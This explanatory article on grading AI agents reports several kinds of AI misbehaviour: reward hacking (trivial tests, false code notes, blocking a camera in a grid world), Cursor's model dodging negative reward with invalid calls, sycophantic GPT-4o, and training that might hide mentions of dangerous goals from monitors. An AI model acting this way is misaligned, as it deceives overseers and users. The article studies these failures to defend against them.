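| Answer only | 53.8% | 18 of 45 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 of 45 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 27 of 45 |

Training on steps alone produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. The model wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves, though many individual calculations were right. The paper's abstract describes the reasoning from step-only training as more valid, but the paper's own measurements contradict this. The exact ranking is uncertain because the test used only 45 problems, but the low validity score for step-only training is a reason to check whole solutions as well as separate steps.

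A proof checker can replace the judge for reasoning that the model can state formally. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards proofs that pass a machine check, and it also rewards agreement between the reasoning, the proof and the final decision. It doesn't check every sentence the model writes in ordinary language.

Grading the written reasoning can therefore still help when answers are checkable, at least for small models solving mathematics and similar problems. None of these experiments involved an agent choosing actions over many steps, and none measured whether the reasoning remained useful for detecting misbehaviour.

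### What the developer may lose

Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can make it a less reliable record of what the model is doing. Grading only the output has also changed models' reasoning, as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* points out.

How much a developer stands to lose depends on how informative the reasoning was in the first place. Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, that it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate account of how the model reasons. It makes the narrower claim that if Mythos Preview needs a long series of steps to work something out, those steps probably appear in the text. In one test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance on mathematics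 problems, which suggests that the model was relying on the ordinary meaning of the words.

If this is right, ungraded reasoning is better evidence about complicated plans than about simple choices. An agent would probably have to reason in writing to set up an early step that influences a later grader, but if it used the wrong credentials because they were available, it might not mention them.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

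In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases, this code included preference models, which are trained to score responses. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

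According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a separate, earlier error had exposed reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

OpenAI made a similar disclosure in 2026, after building a system to scan its training runs for accidental grading of reasoning. It found cases in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models, but not in GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs.

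OpenAI concluded that the grading had caused no clear reduction in its ability to monitor the models. Its evidence, as Redwood Research describes it, came from three sources:

- Letting the affected graders see the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the rewards they gave.
- A score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
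- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding confident, and the properties did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have raised. The evidence makes a large, general effect unlikely, but these measurements could have missed a small or narrow one.

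In the review's hypothetical example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marks it down only in those runs. The affected runs were 1.5% of all runs, so the grader would mark down 15 runs in every million. Average rewards would barely move, and the monitoring score could stay the same while the model learned not to mention the goal. The reviewer thought it about 3% likely that the training had suppressed mentions of such goals or of something similarly concerning.

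The total amount of training is commercially secret, but the review argues that even fifteen runs in a million could exceed the training in almost all published research on the question. OpenAI's own experiments partly address this concern, but they tested common features of the reasoning, and rare statements about goals might respond differently.

Even in the hypothetical case, a monitor would probably notice if the model planned a harmful action, but the developer would lose an early warning about the model's goals. Some of OpenAI's reassurances rest on evidence it did not publish, so an outsider who doesn't trust the company has less reason to accept its conclusion.

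### Choosing what to do with the reasoning

For most agents, the safest default is to leave the reasoning out of every grader's input. A monitor can still read it, as long as its verdict isn't used as a reward. Anthropic says it doesn't train directly against its monitors. When one reveals reward hacking, the company looks for the cause, such as a faulty reward or a weakness in the environment, and fixes it. In the payment task, if the agent's reasoning includes a plan to exploit a weak test, the developer should strengthen the test rather than mark down the reasoning.

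The disclosures show that a policy of leaving reasoning out is not enough unless someone checks what the graders receive. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of grader input. If 8% of inputs contained reasoning, a sample of that size would miss the problem about once in 4,000 times. It would have at most about a 1% chance of catching the earlier Opus 4.6 error, so rare errors call for an automated scan. Developers can also test whether a grader's score depends on the reasoning, as a later section explains.

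Grading only the format is a smaller intervention. A program can check that the reasoning and the answer are in the right places without judging what the reasoning contains. DeepSeek-R1's format reward did this, but such a reward does not encourage clear or relevant reasoning.

A grader can also reward readable reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. After any explicit statement of the answer is removed, the second model answers twice, once with the original question and once without it. If the two answers match, the reasoning counts as sufficient. When a small model was trained with a reward for answers alone, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding sufficiency to the reward raised it again without lowering accuracy.

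A model could exploit this reward by copying the question into its reasoning. The improvement remained under a stricter measure that removed paraphrases of the question, so copying does not explain all of it. But the reward still depends on the content of the reasoning, and the experiment does not show that the text became a better guide to the model's intentions, only that it became easier to follow.

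Some developers will accept a loss of evidence in return for better working, for example in a tutoring system whose purpose is to show students correct steps. It may be possible to avoid much of that loss by asking for the working as part of the answer and grading it there. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write a mathematical proof followed by an assessment of its own proof. If the format is correct, the reward is

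0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment

The grader scores the proof as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model predicts that score in its assessment. If the proof is fatally flawed and scores 0, the model earns nothing for claiming it is perfect, but earns 0.24 for giving itself 0 and explaining the flaws accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1. As with the confessions described earlier, admitting a fault never reduces the reward for the main work.

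Shao and colleagues trained their grader to match experts' scores, so it could earn full reward for the right score while citing faults that did not exist. They added a second grader to check the cited faults, and the average quality of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second grader produced those figures, so they are not an independent measure.

For the payment task, the same approach would mean asking the agent for a short diagnosis that names the cause of the double charge and cites the test that reproduces it. A grader could check the diagnosis against the log and the code without seeing the chain of thought. Grading a model's stated intentions is harder to justify, because the grader has no proof or test result to check them against.

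## Grading what happens after the run

Even if the patch in the payment task handles a timeout correctly in hidden tests, the shop could still charge customers twice next month. Evidence about that arrives only after the run ends, when maintainers merge or reject the patch, the user comes back with a correction, or complaints start again. These downstream signals can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

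Results that arrive after the run are hard to train on. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a real project merges at most one patch for a bug, so there is usually no group to compare. The result may take weeks, and by then training may have changed the model that wrote the patch. It is also unclear how much the agent's work contributed to the result. A maintainer may rewrite half of a patch before merging it, or reject a good one because the project's plans have changed.

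Such accidents average out only over many runs. Suppose maintainers merge 70% of an agent's careful patches and 60% of its careless ones. A grader would need about 180 patches of each kind for the expected difference in merge rates to be twice its standard error.

The agent can also raise its score by influencing whatever produces the signal. A description that plays down a patch's risks may make a merge more likely, and a flattering tone may earn a better rating.

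Missing signals create another gap. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on signals from real use. It originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Part of the reward also came from the model's edits, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. That habit is harder to correct because a question is sometimes the right response.

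### Tracing merged code back to a session

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used records of real work with coding agents to train a critic, a model that reads part of a session and predicts whether the work will succeed. They divided each conversation into segments that ran from a user's request to the point where the agent declared the work finished. They then searched the tool results for commit identifiers and linked each commit (a saved set of changes) to the segment that produced it. They left ambiguous cases unlabelled.

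Commits belong to a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project. The simplest label is whether maintainers merged the request, but every segment linked to it then gets the same label, even if later work overwrote what that segment contributed. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured code survival:

survival = lines that remain in the final merged change ÷ lines the segment's commits added or modified

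If a segment wrote 120 lines and 90 of them remain, its survival is 0.75. Of 151,837 segments, only 6% had a merge label and 4% had a survival label.

To make use of the segments without success labels, Wang and colleagues had the model o3 mark 24 features of every segment without seeing its outcome. Thirteen concern the agent's conduct, such as insufficient testing or risky actions without permission. Nine concern the user's next message, such as frustration or a request to undo the work, and two concern infrastructure failures. The 4-billion-parameter critic learned to predict these features for all segments, and success for the few with labels.

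The table shows how well three versions of the critic predicted survival and chose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench task. AUC is the chance that the critic scores a random success above a random failure. The SWE-bench results cover only the 148 tasks on which some attempts passed the tests and others failed.

| Critic's training | AUC for survival | Success rate of chosen attempts |
|---|---|---|
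| Benchmark runs only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Survival labels | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival labels and 24 features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark results was no better than chance at predicting which code would survive, so a test score may be a poor substitute for a real outcome. Training on survival also helped the critic find attempts that passed the tests. The features made it more reliable across agents. Without them, when choosing among four attempts, the critic beat random choice by 7.0 points on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random choice on runs by Claude Opus 4.5. With them, it beat random choice by 3.9 points on the Sonnet runs and 2.6 points on the Opus runs.

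An AUC of 0.69 is still modest, and it depends on counting only code that survives in full as a success. When survival of half the code was enough, the AUC fell to 0.54. Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is a better label than merging, citing AUCs of 0.69 against 0.58. But that advantage is uncertain, because they tested each critic on its own label, and without the 24 features the AUCs were 0.65 and 0.64.

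They also used the critic to choose examples for a coding model to imitate. The model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before this training and 46.2% after imitating random segments. It solved 47.8% after imitating segments that the critic rated highly, a gain of only six tasks in 500 over the original model, and 50.4% after imitating segments whose code had survived in full. Where real outcomes were available, choosing examples by them therefore worked better than choosing by the critic's predictions.

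Wang and colleagues also propose using the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but their experiments used it only to choose among finished attempts and to select examples, which is an easier test. An agent that leaves no traceable commit gets no survival label, much like Composer's broken calls. Survival is also measured only up to the merge, so a patch that causes double charges a month later can still score 1.

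### User approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

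Before the release, users in a small OpenAI trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the users' response. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose answers that people enjoyed but that served them badly.

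OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday, it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its explanation of the problem is an early assessment. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

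OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The distinction matters because users often rate an answer before acting on it. A thumbs-up then records what the user expects to happen, and the answer may have created that expectation.

### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to remove this influence. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, simulates what the user decides to do after a conversation and the consequences of that decision. The rater sees those consequences before giving a score.

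The simulator must generate the consequences of a decision without access to the conversation. If a chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the claim may persuade the simulated customer to buy it, but it can't change the television that arrives. The simulator can still make mistakes, but the chatbot's answers can't cause them, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic.

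In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers on three products. It could see all the products' features, while the customers had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues used language models as the customers and raters during training. When the raters scored the chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but the customers' purchases got worse. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, though neither did. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the products had it.

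Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. They scored each decision as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a person who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $400 scored 0.8.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
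|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so a developer relying on immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the one that gave better advice.

The consequences in this experiment were easy to simulate because a product either had the feature or lacked it. For the payment patch, a developer could replay recorded purchases with added timeouts, but that would not show how the patch interacts with code written later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more adaptive simulations.

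### Rewarding a step without waiting for its result

Even an accurate outcome signal can reinforce multi-step reward hacking. For example, an agent might leave a false note in the payment code to help a weak patch pass.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping realised results out of the reward for earlier steps. The name is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose, at step i, the action that maximises

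rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward for a step and γ is the discount factor. MONA trains it to maximise only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The approval is a forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent can therefore still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

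Suppose an honest note and a false note in the payment code each earn 0.5 when the agent writes them, because the overseer can't tell them apart. The grader that reads the final patch gives it 0.6 on average after an honest note and 0.9 after a false one. With γ equal to 1, ordinary training favours the false note, because its total is 1.4 and the honest note's is 1.1. Under MONA both notes score 0.5, so training doesn't favour the false one, even though nobody has detected the lie.

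In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah stress that the overseer must base approval on how good a step seems, without checking what actually happened. The overseer may ask the agent for an explanation, consult another model or spend many hours on research, but may not use step scores derived from outcomes. This excludes the process reward models of Choudhury and of Xi and colleagues, which learn from the results of earlier games or searches.

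Applying MONA to an existing system is fairly simple. The developer splits each recorded run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on the episodes with an ordinary algorithm.

### What the incentive theorem proves

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective removes the incentive to set up later rewards. They use a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if doing so could increase its reward. In the diagram, this is true exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action.

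In ordinary training, an action affects the current state and, through it, every later state in the run. Every later reward is also credited to the action, so the agent has an incentive to control those states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. Neither depends on later states that the action affects, so the agent has no incentive to control what comes later.

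An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to control the approval, for example by making a poor step sound useful. MONA therefore doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, in which one action earns a high score that it doesn't deserve. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an overseer can usually judge a single step more easily than a long plan, and that a single step can do less damage.

The theorem also describes incentives and doesn't guarantee behaviour. The steps that set up an exploit might happen to be the ones that look best to the overseer. A model might bring a goal from earlier training and use one step to commit itself to pursuing that goal later. Training on later steps could still change the model's behaviour on earlier ones through spillover.

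### Correct tests that are trivial to pass

In Farquhar and colleagues' main coding experiment, an agent first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for coverage, meaning how much of the problem they tested. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length.

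The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was already good at such problems. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was whether the score for the code also reinforced the writing of the tests.

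After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem that required capitalising the first and last letters of every word, the agent from ordinary training tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

By about step 500, ordinary training had produced clear reward hacking. Asked to sort a list of numbers, the agent wrote the same test ten times, each with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. Every test was correct because the list was already sorted, and the code passed them all. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. That takes eight more characters, so the length penalty gave the useless answer a slightly higher reward than the right one. Later in training, the ordinarily trained agent switched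 to repeating one test and returning a constant.

Ordinary training earned the higher reward, but MONA's code did better on high-quality tests that were not used in training. The scores for the tests the agent wrote were a process reward, so this experiment also shows that grading intermediate steps doesn't prevent multi-step reward hacking if later rewards still reinforce those steps. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the MONA agent had also tried writing trivial tests, but training had not reinforced them.

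MONA's advantage didn't depend on an overseer with great foresight. The score didn't favour broad coverage, so the agent probably kept a habit of varied testing that ordinary training destroyed. MONA couldn't remove a single-step exploit, in which the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned its expected answer. The agent did this in some cases, but the length penalty made it a poor strategy.

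### Blocking the camera

Two steps is a short run for an agent, so Farquhar and colleagues also studied longer runs in a simple grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per move. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

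Farquhar and colleagues computed a perfect approval score from an agent that behaved as intended. With this score, an agent trained on one step at a time pushed in one box and left the camera alone. As the training horizon grew to include more future steps, the agent blocked the camera more often. When they added noise to the score, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Some horizons still gave good performance without reward hacking, but a developer without a record of the true behaviour would have trouble finding them.

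They also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA taught it the intended behaviour instead. A method might seem safe only because its agent never discovers the exploit, but this agent already knew it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, asked what happens when the approval comes from a trained model. Heath trained simple classifiers to predict how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and to reward hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The table compares Heath's best run with results that the original team had released:

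| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from the released data, so they are not an independent replication. The third row comes from one run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might improve the agent or bring the reward hacking back.

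Heath's classifiers also needed training examples of reward hacking. These are easy to label in a small grid world, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise the exploit. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether a practical overseer can give approval good enough to teach the task.

### Choosing between forecasts and outcomes

An outcome signal can correct an overseer's mistakes. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. An agent could still learn such a move through ordinary training, because it led to wins, but a MONA agent would never receive credit for the later success. However, ordinary training would also reward a deception that unexpectedly succeeded.

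MONA thus gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, but the agent can still outperform the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent gets at least as much reward as an expert if the approval for each step equals the reward the expert could expect from that point onward. This is because the agent chooses the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval, and the expert's own choice is always one of the options. The agent can get more reward than the expert by finding better steps that the overseer recognises but wouldn't have thought of.

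An overseer may lack the context to recognise which of an agent's requests are worthwhile. For example, after hours of reading payment code, an agent might ask to inspect the currency conversion logs for a good reason that is hard to explain. The overseer would have to distinguish that request from many similar ones that lead nowhere.

A commenter on the blog post similarly objected that agents would learn to take actions that look good to a judge but accomplish nothing. Someone replied that the overseer can see the history and correct course, for example by approving a step back after it has approved a click on the wrong link. They also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which should prevent many simple errors without revealing how the whole run ends. This is plausible for a task such as booking a restaurant, but the experiments did not test it.

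What the overseer predicts matters as much as how accurately it predicts. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that it predict an action's usefulness without observing what the agent does next. They warn that a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, might notice an exploit and predict a high reward without reporting that anything is wrong. In the test-writing task, a market on the final score would favour trivial tests, because they make a high score likely. The overseer needs to predict whether the tests will help produce correct code.

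Simulated consequences are even riskier in this setting. If the overseer finishes the task in a simulator and bases its approval on the result, the agent has an incentive to steer the overseer into completing an exploit. Liang and colleagues' method suits a chatbot whose advice the user acts on once. For an agent that takes many steps, the developer would have to make sure that early actions couldn't manipulate the simulated result.

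In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. They advised making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the payment agent, this might be a complete set of tests or a proposed patch, since the overseer could judge either more easily than a one-line edit.

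The developer can still collect production results and compare them with the overseer's forecasts. If patches that the overseer approved keep failing, its instructions or methods need work. But automatically retraining the overseer to approve whatever preceded success would bring back part of the original problem, because some of those successes may have come from unnoticed exploits.

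## Choosing checkpoints when not every step can be graded

Most developers can't afford expert judgement of every step in a run of 50 tool calls. They can grade a few intermediate points, called checkpoints, and rely on the final result for everything else. How many checkpoints they need depends on how much they can learn about earlier steps from the final result.

### How evidence about an early step fades

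*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies this problem in factories and supply chains as well as in AI reasoning. In its model, the work is always in one of a few states, such as "on track", "minor error" or "fatal error", and each step moves it between states with fixed probabilities. The final grader checks only whether the finished work passes. The developer wants to use many such results to learn whether the agent usually performs a certain early step well or badly.

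Later steps make this harder because they can repair a bad start or spoil a good one. Suppose the work is either right or wrong, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it. A good early step leaves the work right and a bad one leaves it wrong, so at first the chance of being right differs by 100 percentage points. The difference falls to 90 points after one more step, 81 after two, about 12 after 20, and about half a point after 50.

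The general formula uses four quantities:

- n is the number of runs whose final results the developer has.
- d is the number of steps between the early step and the final result.
- Δ² measures how much the state of the work differs immediately after a good and a bad version of the step. It is a chi-squared divergence, which is zero if the two versions lead to the same mix of states.
- η is the largest share of that difference that can survive one more step. It lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is 0.9² = 0.81, because the measure squares the differences.

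After d steps, the remaining evidence is at most η^d × Δ². Telling a good step from a bad one takes at least about 1 ÷ (η^d × Δ²) runs, apart from a small correction for the error rate the developer will accept. Setting this equal to n and solving for d gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon:

d = ln(nΔ²) ÷ ln(1/η)

Emadi's example is a chip factory with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and a Δ² of 0.2, so ln(nΔ²) is about 7.6. If η is 0.85, the horizon is about 47 steps, so final tests can't show whether the first few stages work properly. If η is 0.90, it is 72 steps and final tests are enough.

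The formula gives the maximum distance final results could reach, and a real learner may do worse. In one of Emadi's simulations, the predicted horizon was 26 steps, but a simple classifier was already guessing by about step 23.

A step beyond the horizon isn't always worth grading. With 10,000 runs and a success rate near one half, a step at the horizon changes the success rate by only about half a percentage point. If the agent nearly always repairs a poor start, a developer who cares only about success loses little by leaving that start ungraded. A checkpoint is more valuable when the agent usually fails regardless of its early steps. For example, an agent that can't yet write a working patch gets no reward for diagnosing the double charge correctly, but it will need that skill once its patches improve. A checkpoint also helps if an early step can do harm that the final result doesn't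 show.

### Why more runs are a poor substitute

Doubling the number of runs extends the horizon by ln 2 ÷ ln(1/η) steps, or about four steps at η = 0.85 and seven at η = 0.90.

Extra attempts at the same task add even less, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the results of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then W attempts are worth only

W ÷ (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, ten attempts are worth 3.6, and no number of attempts is worth more than five. Even that fivefold gain would extend the horizon by only about ten steps at η = 0.85.

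Emadi checked this on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems described earlier. The correlation between a language model's attempts at a problem was about 0.49, and 16 attempts were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

This limit applies to conclusions drawn across many tasks. If a developer saves one state of a run and samples many independent continuations from it, each continuation still improves the estimate of that state's chance of success. But the developer must then detect the small difference that the early step makes, and extra continuations don't make it larger.

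### How many checkpoints, and where to put them

With checkpoints, a step only needs to affect the next checkpoint, not the final result, for a grader to have evidence about it. The hardest step to assess is the one with the longest wait before the next grade. If evidence fades at the same rate at every step, the best fixed schedule spaces the checkpoints evenly, because that makes the longest gap as short as possible. With m checkpoints in a run of H steps, the longest gap is then H ÷ (m + 1), rounded up.

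The table applies Emadi's formulas to a 50-step run with η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2. Checking the final result costs 1 and each checkpoint costs 5, the same ratio as in the chip example.

| Checkpoints | Longest gap | Minimum runs | Minimum total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 16,900 | 16,900 |
| 1 | 25 | 291 | 1,740 |
| 4 | 10 | 25 | 530 |
| 9 | 5 | 11 | 520 |
| 49 | 1 | 6 | 1,450 |

The first checkpoint saves the most runs. Going from four checkpoints to nine saves almost none, and grading every step takes nearly three times as many runs as grading nine. These run counts are theoretical minimums for judging a single step, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

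If the number of runs is fixed, the developer needs enough checkpoints to keep every gap within the horizon. A 200-step run with a horizon of 47 needs at least four. Emadi proves that to keep the number of runs from growing exponentially, the number of checkpoints must grow almost in proportion to the length of the run.

When some steps lose more evidence than others, the developer adds up each step's loss, ln(1/η), from the start of the run. The developer places the first checkpoint at the last point where the total is still within the budget ln(nΔ²), then restarts the sum from there to place the next one. This greedy rule uses the fewest checkpoints possible.

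Emadi applies the rule to a customer's 50 contacts with a company. The first 11 have η = 0.6 and the rest have η = 0.95. With 1,000 customers, a Δ² of 0.3 and a correction for a 10% error rate, the budget is about 5.9. The first 11 contacts use 5.6 of that budget, so the rule places a checkpoint at contact 16, and the remaining contacts need no other checkpoint. Even spacing would put the single checkpoint at contact 25, too late to assess the earliest contacts.

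A developer has to estimate η to use the rule for an agent. Emadi suggests sampling continuations from different starting points and measuring how much they overlap. More overlap means a smaller η and a shorter horizon. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more varied, can reduce η.

Emadi tested the horizon and the spacing only on simulated chains, with η set in advance. In a 20-step chain with three checkpoints, the worst-case error was 0.41 with even spacing, 0.69 with one randomly chosen schedule, and 0.77 when the checkpoints were bunched near the start or the end. Nobody has shown that 0.85 or 0.90 is a realistic value of η for a coding agent.

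The other GSM8K test shows that a checkpoint's usefulness depends on what its grader can detect. Emadi used an automatic arithmetic check to score the steps of 50 solutions. In eight of them, at least 80% of the steps passed but the final answer was wrong, so adding up step scores would have given them a high reward. In six of the eight, every step passed because the check couldn't detect mistakes in setting up the problem or reading off the answer, and adding checkpoints with the same grader wouldn't have helped.

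### When final results are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) are more optimistic in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the run.

Their method starts with a fixed set of runs, each labelled only with its total reward. It finds step rewards that add up to the observed totals as closely as possible, then gives them to an ordinary learning algorithm as if someone had graded every step. Apart from a logarithmic term, the error in estimating how well a new policy will perform is at most proportional to

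H^1.5 × √(C ÷ n)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. C, the measure of coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some situation and how often the recorded runs took it there. If the new policy always takes an action that the recorded runs took half the time in that situation, the ratio for that action is 2.

The theorem requires C to be bounded, the outcome to be the sum of the step rewards, and the method's candidates to include the true step rewards. Emadi argues that the first condition fails in long chains where any step can go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time, only about one run in 70,000 reaches step 50 without an error. A perfect agent would always do so, so C would be about 70,000.

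However, Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that good coverage isn't enough. If the outcome is a sum, learning from outcome labels alone multiplies the number of runs needed by H. If the outcome is a success only when every step succeeds, learning can take about 2^H runs, even when C is at most 2.

A lock with 20 two-way switches illustrates the difference. Random attempts set each switch correctly half of the time, so coverage is good. If the lock displays how many switches are correct, a few hundred attempts are enough to work out the combination. If it only opens or stays shut, about one attempt in a million opens it, and each failure rules out only one combination. The optimistic result therefore depends on the assumption that outcomes are sums, and without it learning can be exponentially harder even when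 coverage is good.

A hidden test suite that an agent must pass in full gives no credit for partial progress. A trained model can still succeed often enough to learn from it, because it doesn't choose its actions at random. The coding agent in *Orchard*, for instance, often succeeded before reinforcement learning began, and outcome rewards alone improved it further. Developers can also make outcomes more informative by recording which requirements a patch meets instead of a single pass or fail.

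Both theorems concern learning from a fixed set of runs, but agents usually train on runs they generate themselves. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds a fundamental separation between outcome and step feedback when agents generate their own runs.

If a developer can restart an agent from intermediate states, they can also use outcomes to score steps. Jia and colleagues prove that the change an action makes to a policy's expected result is a valid process reward, while the expected result itself can be misleading. This supports scoring progress, as Xi and colleagues did, and not just the chance of success.

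### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Debugging an agent requires knowing which step ruined a particular run, though learning a good policy doesn't. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and biology. Human annotators marked the first wrong decision that sent the task off course in each run. They agreed fairly well on its position (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

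Six leading models then tried to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best located it exactly in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. The best models came within three steps of it about half the time. On the biology runs, which were much shorter, the best score was 63.2%.

Step labels can improve on this. Rahman and colleagues used them to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, and report that it located mistakes better than the much larger judges. They multiplied its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on incorrect steps, because averaging the two would have given it a score of 50% for approving everything. When Scout chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt.

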